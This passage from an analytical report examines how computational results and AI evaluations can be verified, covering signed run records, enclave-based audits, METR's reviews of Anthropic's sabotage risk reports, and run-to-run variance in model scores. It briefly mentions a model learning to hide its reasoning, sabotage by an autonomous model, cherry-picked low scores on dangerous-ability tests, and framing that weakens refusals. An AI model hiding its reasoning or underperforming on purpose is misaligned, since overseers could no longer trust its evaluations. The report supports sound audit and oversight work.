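The record can also include claims about the run, each with a reason. In the example in TRACE's *TRO Declaration Format*, the claim that the package lists all the input data rests on the claim that the computer was offline, which in turn rests on the system's stated ability to cut the connection. No further reason is given, so the reader has to believe the organisation. Li and colleagues let organisations meet the offline condition differently, so one system may cut the connection automatically while another may only confirm that the user switched it off.

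Readers must also trust the disclosure review, because they can't check that the reviewers changed only what confidentiality required. Publishing the hash of the raw table would not solve this, and it could reveal what the reviewers removed. If the public table lacked a single small number, anyone could try one value after another until the hash matched.

Vilhuber acknowledges that these records cannot confirm that a package is complete or an analysis correct, and that the organisation vouches only for having followed its own process. A program that prints 12.4 without calculating anything would get a valid record, although anyone who read the code would notice.

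TRACE also does little to address selective reporting. A system may run dozens of analyses a week and sign only those the researcher decides to publish, which avoids the work of signing exploratory analyses. If the economist tried twelve versions of the pay gap analysis and published one, the public would get an accurate record of that version but no record of the other eleven.

### SIVACOR, the working version

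SIVACOR (Scalable Infrastructure for Validation of Computational Social Science Research), the reference implementation of TRACE, is already online. An author uploads a replication package to the website, which runs it in a standard software environment and returns a signed package.

The American Economic Association is testing the service with selected authors. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your code for computational verification*, authors in the pilot can submit the signed package in place of the original one, and the data editor does not need to run it again. The lab's internal instructions, the AEA Data Editor's *Running author-provided check cases*, limit the pilot to packages that use only one statistics program, either Stata or R. If authors have only tested the code in a standard environment on their own computers, the lab still runs it, or sends it to SIVACOR if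 the run takes more than two hours. The lab is right to treat these cases differently, since authors could edit a log file from their own computers.

Vilhuber estimates that 20–40% of the association's submissions could go through SIVACOR. The service seldom records the original run, though, because the economist normally gets the 12.4 result on another computer and repeats the run on SIVACOR months later. This saves the journal time, but somebody still has to run the code twice.

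It also does little for restricted data so far, because the association tells authors not to upload confidential files to the public website. A data centre could run its own copy of SIVACOR internally. Vilhuber says that central banks and the World Bank are already building TRACE functions into their systems. SIVACOR's developers are also working on automatically removing files from a package, which confidential projects would need.

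SIVACOR's description suggests another use, in which a statistical agency would offer a public copy of its computing environment with privacy-preserving data in place of the real records. Researchers would test their code there and get a signed record that it runs, and the agency would then run the code on the real data. The first record would have the same weakness as any run on synthetic data, but it would spare the agency's staff from debugging other people's programs, which might make them more willing to help.

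The idea is older than TRACE. *BEAT* (2018) describes a European web platform for machine learning experiments on data that users could not download, such as biometric records. Only administrators could load the raw data. After an experiment finished, its author could freeze the code, data and settings to prevent edits. Other users could rerun the experiment even if the author kept the source code hidden. Rerunning it depends on the platform staying online, whereas a TRACE record is a file that anyone can keep.

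### Signed results as a condition of publication

Computer scientists often run experiments on their own machines, without a data centre to monitor them. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, a position paper from May 2026 that has since been revised, Keita and Homan (2026) argue that conferences should still require a signed record. "Nonrepudiable" means that authors cannot later alter or deny what their computation produced.

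An observer program would monitor the experiment as it runs. The proposal defines the experiment's inputs as the code, the configuration (settings, random seeds and choice of data), the hardware and the dataset. The observer would produce a signed record with hashes of the code, the configuration and everything the experiment printed. The record would also include a hardware fingerprint, the reported scores, and measurements of processor and memory use.

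Keita and Homan set six requirements:

- The observer must not change the computation.
- It must never access the dataset, though it may record the dataset's size and how the program handles it.
- The reported scores must be tied to one particular run, with a plausible amount of hardware activity.
- Any later change to the record must be detectable.
- Somebody other than the author must hold the signing key.
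- Anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author.

They state the resulting guarantee as a formula. *R* is the record that the observer made, and *R\** is a record that a cheating author presents with a signature *σ\**. Then

Pr[*σ\** is valid for *R\** and *R\** ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*(signature) + *ε*(hash),

where the two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two different records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. The formula protects the record after the observer has made it, so if someone fooled the observer during the run, *R* itself is false and passes the check.

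In their own implementation, K-Veritas, the author puts two words in front of the usual command. K-Veritas then captures the program's output, hashes the source files and measures hardware use every second. At the end it sends a single 64-character hash to a remote service, which signs it. One public record covers the training of a small language model, which took 2 hours and 23 minutes and used up to 99% of the graphics processor. Another covers a run of 1.8 seconds and is marked as having too little hardware data to judge. The experiment is still very small, with 43 records in the public registry in October 2026.

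In practice, the requirement that the observer never access the dataset leaves room for some local access. K-Veritas can include hashes of data files in the record, which means reading the files, but this happens on the author's machine and the remote service never receives the data. That may satisfy a company whose contract forbids sharing. A secure data centre would still have to approve the program and find a way to get the hash out of an isolated network.

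K-Veritas handles discarded results better than TRACE. It reports every run, including failed ones, to the service when the run ends, and the final record includes the total number of runs and the number the author kept. Authors can still explore without the observer and switch it on for the last run.

Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system can still cheat by feeding the observer false measurements. They also discuss a script that keeps the hardware busy and then prints invented scores, and argue that writing one takes most of the work of real research. That seems wrong, because keeping a graphics processor running for two hours is easy, while finding a method that scores 94.7% may take a year. The source code is a better defence. It normally comes with the record, so a reader could spot the trick, although K-Veritas lets authors withhold files and publish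 only their hashes.

They propose that conferences make signed records voluntary at first, then expected, and finally compulsory, which they think would take three to eight years. They take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over what counts as a valid result, so they want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard and several services to issue signatures.

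### Testing an AI model inside sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, makes it harder for the computer's owner to cheat. It is a sealed area of a processor with encrypted memory that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that cannot leave the chip. An outsider compares this hash with that of the published software and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The outsider also sends a new random number for the hardware to include in its reply, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

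Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for AI tests in which neither side wants to show its material to the other. The developer wants to keep the model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. An audit has these steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will ask and grade them.
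2. An enclave starts with publicly known software, creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes the public one with a hardware signature.
3. The developer and the auditor check that signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and grading program.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in an inner sandbox and produces one overall score.
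5. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement containing hashes of the model and the test. Then it shuts down.

Only the score and the signed hashes leave the enclave. (In the published pseudocode, the enclave signs the two hashes but not the score. This is presumably a slip, since the text says that the signature covers the score as well.)

A later user can also ask for proof that the model answering their questions is the one that was tested. Without this proof, a developer could have one model tested and offer customers another, even if the test were rerun.

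For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues rented a machine with Amazon's Nitro enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. To fit the model in the enclave's memory, they stored each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. They ran it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum tests article summarization, and ToxicChat tests whether user messages provoke offensive replies.

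| | Enclave | Plain processor | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

(A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English.)

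Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU score to the compression and to a limit on how much text the model could take in at once. The gap may be smaller than the table suggests. In the text, they report 57.4% for the enclave model when unreadable answers are left out, and they also mention a score of 54.6% for the GPU version. If the GPU version's 58.9% also leaves out unreadable answers, the two models differ by only 1.5 points on that measure.

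The signed score applies to the compressed model. The design lets a developer offer customers the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. A hardware signature proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so a regulator would need separate evidence of that.

The signature also covers only one run. On a larger plain processor, the same compressed model scored 48.6% on MMLU, four points below its score on the smaller one. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in how the model picks its words.

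### What the enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their own prices, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the ratio of the plain processor's price, $2.61, to the GPU's.

Most of the extra time and cost comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave generated text only about 10% more slowly than the plain processor with the same number of cores. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a machine twice the size, with half the cores reserved for the enclave. On a test that needs 500,000 tokens, the enclave would take about 75 hours and cost $29, while the GPU would take about 40 minutes and cost 60 cents. Many auditors could afford the $29, but a three-day wait for a small model is hard to accept, and the largest models would not fit.

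Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, can now work as part of an enclave. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues expected this to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary GPU use, but they did not test it. They noted that the technology did not yet work across several GPUs, which large models need.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites more recent work by two companies: a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which model and software versions it accepts, and a technical design from Anthropic. Bicakci concludes that running language models in enclaves is becoming practical, but reports no speeds or prices. The factor of 48 comes from an early prototype without a GPU, so it is a poor guide to what such an audit would cost today.

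### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, would remove that requirement. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. A developer could publish the hash of a model, an auditor the hash of a test, and the proof would show that this model scores 51.4% on this test.

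Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks. Bicakci considers them impractical for language models with tens of billions of parameters, because generating a proof takes far more time and memory than running the model. In April 2026 he called them a medium-to-long-term option. Schnabl and colleagues had also decided against using them in their audits because the proofs were orders of magnitude slower.

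The method may become practical sooner for the pay gap paper because its calculation is far smaller. But somebody would have to translate the economist's statistical program into a form that a proof system can handle, whereas TRACE's developers chose signatures that work with ordinary code. A proof can also be valid even if the tax records are invented.

### Whom the reader has to trust

Each of these methods asks the reader to trust somebody different about what happened during the run:

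| Method | Whom the reader must trust | How a false result could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun by an outsider | The verifier | The verifier repairs the code or accepts help without reporting it |
| Organisation's signature | Whoever runs the computer and holds the key | Staff interfere with the run, or someone steals the key |
| Hardware signature | The chip's manufacturer | An attacker breaks the chip's protection |

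The organisation's signature has a clear advantage for the pay gap paper because readers already depend on the data centre for genuine records, so they don't have to trust anyone new. Vilhuber also argues that data centres have no stake in any particular paper. He would like universities to sign records too, but they have more of a stake because they benefit when their own researchers publish striking results.

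The argument fails completely if the author's company owns the data. Surgisphere could have set up a signing system and signed records of its own runs. To address this, TRACE proposes that a journal examine an organisation's procedures before accepting its first record, after which other journals can rely on that judgement. This saves work, but if the first journal is careless, the others repeat its mistake.

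Hardware signatures suit parties that distrust each other, such as an AI developer and an auditor, because neither has to run the computer for the other. But Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor a false memory layout. They suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever one they trust. That makes the score more credible, but breaking any one of the chips could then expose the questions, which would be a serious drawback if the questions are hazardous.

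When the students at Cornell rerun an analysis, they find out whether a stranger can follow the instructions, and they notice when a data source has no citation or a table in the paper has no matching output. Neither kind of signature can do this. With a signed record, somebody still has to compare the signed table with the printed one, but that takes minutes instead of the ten hours that cascad budgets for a paper, and it needs no access to the data. A signed record would therefore be a large improvement for the 131 papers that Vilhuber's team could not rerun, provided the data were held by an organisation that readers have reason to trust.

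## How AI tests with hazardous items are run and checked today

An AI model's score on a test depends on the *evaluation pipeline*: the model version, its prompts and tools, the test items, the sampling settings and the grader. A verifier would need all of these to rerun a test of dangerous abilities, but the developer usually keeps the model secret, and the test's owner usually does the same with any *hazardous test items*, the questions and tasks that are too dangerous to publish.

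### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes an experimental situation, often with an image, and asks for a diagnosis or a next step.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 working virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own lab experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio also asked non-experts to try the questions using web searches, and dropped those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

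Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while the best model in that first round, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8% on the whole test. The experts' low average shows how often one specialist disagrees with the answer that a question's author and reviewers settled on. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently contradicted the answer key. If the key is wrong on those questions, a rerun will mark the same answers wrong again.

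SecureBio does not publish the full VCT, but large developers can get it. Anthropic describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body, in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 (quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*). A developer with a copy can run the test on its own model, grade the answers and publish the score without any outsider taking part.

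Many have done so. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked at the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that the VCT was one of the three publicly described benchmarks they used most. Anthropic has published a chart showing that Claude's score on the VCT rose from below the expert baseline to well above it within a year. A recent example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model if its safety tests turn out to have been wrong.

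Readers of a VCT result usually see only a percentage, perhaps next to the experts' average, and may not know which questions it covers. Models can answer the questions either as multiple choice or in their own words, and some testers leave out the questions with images. A second version of the test, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that are text-only. A "VCT score" can therefore refer to all 322 questions in the original version, the 101 of those without images, all 279 in the second version, or its 107 text-only questions.

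### The material SecureBio left out

The VCT is a fairly mild example of a hazardous test. It covers methods that could be misused, but SecureBio left out "a small portion of virology material that we judged excessively hazardous", and the remaining techniques are standard in beneficial research. The lower hazard presumably made it easier to share the questions with several competing companies. Arrangements that work for the VCT may therefore be too loose for the questions whose leak would do the most damage.

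Other tests are more likely to contain such questions. SecureBio has a test on laboratory work with specific human pathogens, which a panel of experts picked as especially worrying if misused. Developers also have their own tests, but Ho and Berg found these described in so little detail that readers mostly have to take the results on trust.

One of Ho and Berg's examples is a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 would help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether a score could go above 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some details must stay secret, but an attacker would learn nothing useful from the range of possible scores or from how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's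 abilities. They add that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport results, because a worrying result could mean extra safety work.

### Rerunning the developer's evaluation

The check closest to reproducibility certification is for an outsider to repeat the developer's evaluation. The outsider would run the same version of the model on the same items, with the same prompts, settings and grader, and compare the new score with the published one.

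Suppose a developer reports 48% on a secret in-house test. A rerun could reveal that the 48% came from an earlier version of the model, that the grading program had skipped some answers, or that the model had been allowed web searches that the report doesn't mention. It would not show whether the questions measure anything important. The verifier would need access to two secrets, the questions and the model, whereas cascad needs access only to the confidential data.

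A verifier who gets 47% must also decide whether that counts as the same result, since a model's score can vary between runs.

### The test's owner runs its own test

From 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio test two unreleased versions of its model GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio ran the more recent version on the VCT at least ten times, at a very high reasoning setting, and reported an average score of 52.0% (± 0.3 points). This was the highest score of any model it had tested, and the model did better than every virologist who had taken the test.

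Test scores can depend heavily on how many questions a model refuses to answer. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, but on SecureBio's test about specific pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio therefore also calculates scores from only the questions that a model answered. If an outsider tests a model through an ordinary customer account, the model could score low because its safeguards worked, and the result would reveal little about the model's knowledge.

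SecureBio did not have to trust OpenAI's questions or grading, so this check is more independent than a rerun. But it does not show whether OpenAI's published numbers are correct. If OpenAI had reported a VCT score for the same version, SecureBio's run would have been closer to a robustness check, testing whether that score held under SecureBio's prompts and settings. If OpenAI had relied on its own virology test, SecureBio's result would have been a replication.

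Some of SecureBio's evidence could not be certified. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions and found that giving a request a harmless purpose could sometimes weaken a refusal. Other experts might have had different conversations and formed a different opinion. Even the VCT run would be hard for an outsider to repeat, because SecureBio's own access to those versions ended on 9 April.

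The most informative comparison would be between a developer's and SecureBio's VCT scores for the same model, both with published settings, but such pairs are hard to find. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 61.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. That is nine points above the 52.0% that SecureBio reported as its highest score, so SecureBio had either not tested this model or got a lower score for it. The two scores may not be comparable, because LLM Stats classifies the VCT as a text benchmark and its score may leave out the questions with images, whereas SecureBio's covers all 322 questions. The gap therefore doesn't show whether either party made a mistake.

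### A reviewer reads the unpublished evidence

An outsider can also check a developer's claims without running the model, by reading material withheld from the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. Two of these reports assess the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Although these two do not concern hazardous test items, they raise the same difficulty because Anthropic redacted parts of them before publication.

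Anthropic says it redacts passages that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and passages that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and Anthropic asks reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out four criteria for judging them:

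- *Scope*: what kind of information is missing, and how much of it.
- *Justification*: whether METR agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gives in public.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality*: whether any hidden passage matters to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the 2025 redactions relatively small and justified on balance. They covered Anthropic's data filtering and training methods, differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that no text was removed without notice. Of the redacted passages, only those comparing the new models with earlier ones were material to METR's assessment. METR recommended summarising them, and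 the final report at least tells readers what kind of evidence METR saw.

The reviewers could also ask questions, which proved useful. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. (Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.) When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not directly verify some other answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but had done only one interview when it published.

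By early 2026 the process had become more routine. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that has five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that if any of the five passages were published in full, Anthropic would suffer some harm and the public would learn little about the risk, but that Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm.

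Those judgements apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then blacked out. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the public should have seen those answers. A company that wanted to avoid criticism of its redactions could leave sensitive evidence out of the report.

A report can leave out important details even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a section that relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met a certain threshold. Five had first given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. From details it received privately, METR learned that one of the five had never directly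 answered the question. The accurate count was 15 who thought the model probably fell short and one who had not answered.

This is the closest METR's reviews come to a reproducibility check, because METR compared a published count with the answers behind it and found a mismatch. The comparison required no model, computing time or hazardous material. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to trust Anthropic's account of what the other four had said.

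Anthropic also had considerable control over what METR could publish. A non-disclosure agreement let the company read each review before publication. It made no changes in 2025. In the 2026 sabotage review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews, although METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Both reviews criticise Anthropic's reasoning in many places despite the veto, but readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

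Some reports also get no outside review. According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review by one of Anthropic's own Claude models, which was given access to internal messages, documents and code. The model may well find errors that a hurried human would miss, but Anthropic produced the report, trained the model and chose what it could see.

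### Four levels of assurance

METR's reviews, SecureBio's tests and a rerun could all be part of a larger audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, with access to confidential information. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief review from a thorough one.

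| Level | Duration | What auditors can see and do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, run their own tests, read some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | See part of a model's inner workings, test logs and decision records; reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations; interview staff | $1 million or more |
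| AAL-3, high | Several years | Have full access to all models, monitor them continuously, examine any area of concern | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, inspect sites without notice | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues propose that, starting at AAL-2, auditors repeat some of a company's evaluations to verify that it conducted them as described. They expect this to expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditors would also check whether the model they are examining is the one customers use. AAL-2 would not reliably catch deliberate deception, because the auditors assume that the evaluations they repeat are representative of the rest.

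At AAL-1 the auditors run their own tests, as SecureBio does, and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were much less sure of those dates.

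The costs are very rough guesses, as the proposal acknowledges. The estimates are far higher than the €500 that cascad charges for a certificate, but an AAL-2 audit also covers security, staff and how the company makes decisions. Repeating a few evaluations would probably account for only a small part of the million dollars.

AI companies change their products far more often than economists revise published papers. Giving a model a new tool or replacing a safety filter can change its behavior, and a company may run several versions at once, some of them only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A certificate for an economics paper doesn't need this rule because the certified version stays the same.

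One proposal to protect both the auditors' and the company's secrets is for auditors to work in secure environments where they cannot take confidential material out and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried software for such environments on sealed hardware, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

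### What companies and governments have promised

Most AI developers have not promised that third parties will replicate their model evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, one of which was third-party replication. Anthropic scored highest on it with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, and both companies could decide whether to involve outsiders at all. No company scored above 25% on letting third parties vet or help design the evaluations.

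All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Such a commitment would rule out Anthropic's right to veto METR's reviews, for example. The scores measure what companies promise in their policies, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests. For instance, SecureBio's week of testing GPT-5.5 was a real outside test, regardless of what OpenAI's policy required.

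A written promise could have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state could more easily enforce an unconditional promise to allow outside reruns than a policy under which the company "may" invite outsiders.

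The United States is moving toward outside audits of AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Illinois's July 2026 law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

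A company can be required to hire an auditor without being required to let the auditor rerun its tests. The auditor can read the safety policy, interview staff and confirm that the company held the meetings it said it would hold, without putting any questions to a model. Even under the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose, a company could pass an AAL-1 audit without anyone repeating its tests. The accord and the Illinois law will therefore lead to reruns only if their detailed rules require them or the auditors insist on them.

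## When a rerun of an AI evaluation counts as the same result

Suppose an auditor reruns the secret test on which a developer reported 48%, and gets 47%. In economics, where a rerun should match to the last digit, that gap would need an explanation. A language model's score usually changes between runs even when nothing else has changed, so the auditor has to know how large a difference to expect. There is no settled standard for this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

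### Chance and rounding

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the draw picks an unlikely token. One different token early in an answer can lead to a different conclusion, so the model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next.

The developers of Jais 3, a family of Arabic language models, ran each model three times on every test and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the draws. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one test with only 100 questions.

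Agents take many steps and use tools, so chance can affect their results at more points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to different strategies. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

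Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, didn't reduce the variation at all in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. It also lowered the share of problems one agent solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%, so a verifier who chose zero for convenience would have tested a much weaker agent than the one in the report.

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a model the same request, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses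 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Different hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across these combinations with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with a 32-bit format. On a 500-problem test, the standard deviation with the 16-bit format was only about one point.

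### Making a model repeat itself

Engineers can remove the rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted related methods.

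Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that repeatable routines can reduce the rate at which a server produces text by up to 74%. They recovered much of the loss by padding batches to a fixed size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for a model whose developers built repeatable routines for it from the start. A commercial service may not want to slow down every customer, but a test with a few hundred questions would take only about four times as long even with the 74% loss.

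Zhao and colleagues guarantee exact repetition only if the hardware, the software and the way the model is split across processors stay the same. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each repeat their own outputs perfectly and still produce different outputs from each other. When Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran a model on their own server with repeatable routines, its answers were much more stable while the server was quiet, but other traffic raised the disagreement between answers 8.4-fold.

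*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes leaving the server as it is and recording everything that affects rounding: the processor model, software versions, number format, how the work is split across processors, and the batch size at each step. A verifier who recreates these conditions can get exactly the same numbers, except from a few routines that add numbers in a truly random order. The check then becomes pass or fail, like the rerun of the pay gap paper.

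An exact match confirms the result for only one set of random draws. A developer who wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could try ten seeds and report the lowest result, which would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The verifier would reproduce that score exactly, just as cascad would reproduce the one analysis an economist chose to report out of twelve. An exact rerun is good evidence that the reported run took place, but the verifier should also run the test with new seeds.

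### Models, tools and graders that change

A verifier needs the same model, but companies regularly update or withdraw theirs. Even an open model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found hosts that cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as wrong answers.

An agent's score also depends on the software and computing power it runs with. Epoch AI reports that changing the *scaffold*, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, shifted GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11% and another model's by up to 15%. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing the agents' computing power moved a score by 6 points. Tasks can also stop working properly over time. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 of its tasks in a new version, some because outside software had changed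 since they were written. In a rerun, an agent that searches live websites may find a page that didn't exist during the original run.

Another language model often grades free-text answers, and it has all the same problems. Zhu and Zhang had a model rank ten candidates, then sent it 100 identical requests a day later. It gave the same complete ranking in only 78 cases. Further tests found about the same agreement within a day as between days, so the model had probably not changed overnight, but the information returned with the answers did not show whether it had.

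| Source of variation | What the parties can fix in advance | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature, seeds, number of runs | The answers, whenever the seeds are new |
| Rounding | Hardware, software, number format, batch sizes | Very little if all of these match |
| Model version | A stored copy of the model and its hash | A hosted model that outsiders know only by name |
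| Tools and websites | Scaffold, computing power, time limits, saved web pages | Anything the agent looks up live |
| Model grader | A stored copy, its instructions and settings | Its verdicts, if it runs on a shared service |

### How far apart two honest runs can be

Suppose the parties have fixed everything except the random draws. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly, and let *n* be the number of questions. If the answers are independent, the variance of one run's score is

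Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *n*².

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. A question it gets right half the time adds the most. The difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run, and about 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Two honest runs should therefore usually differ by no more than

1.96 × √(2 Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *n*.

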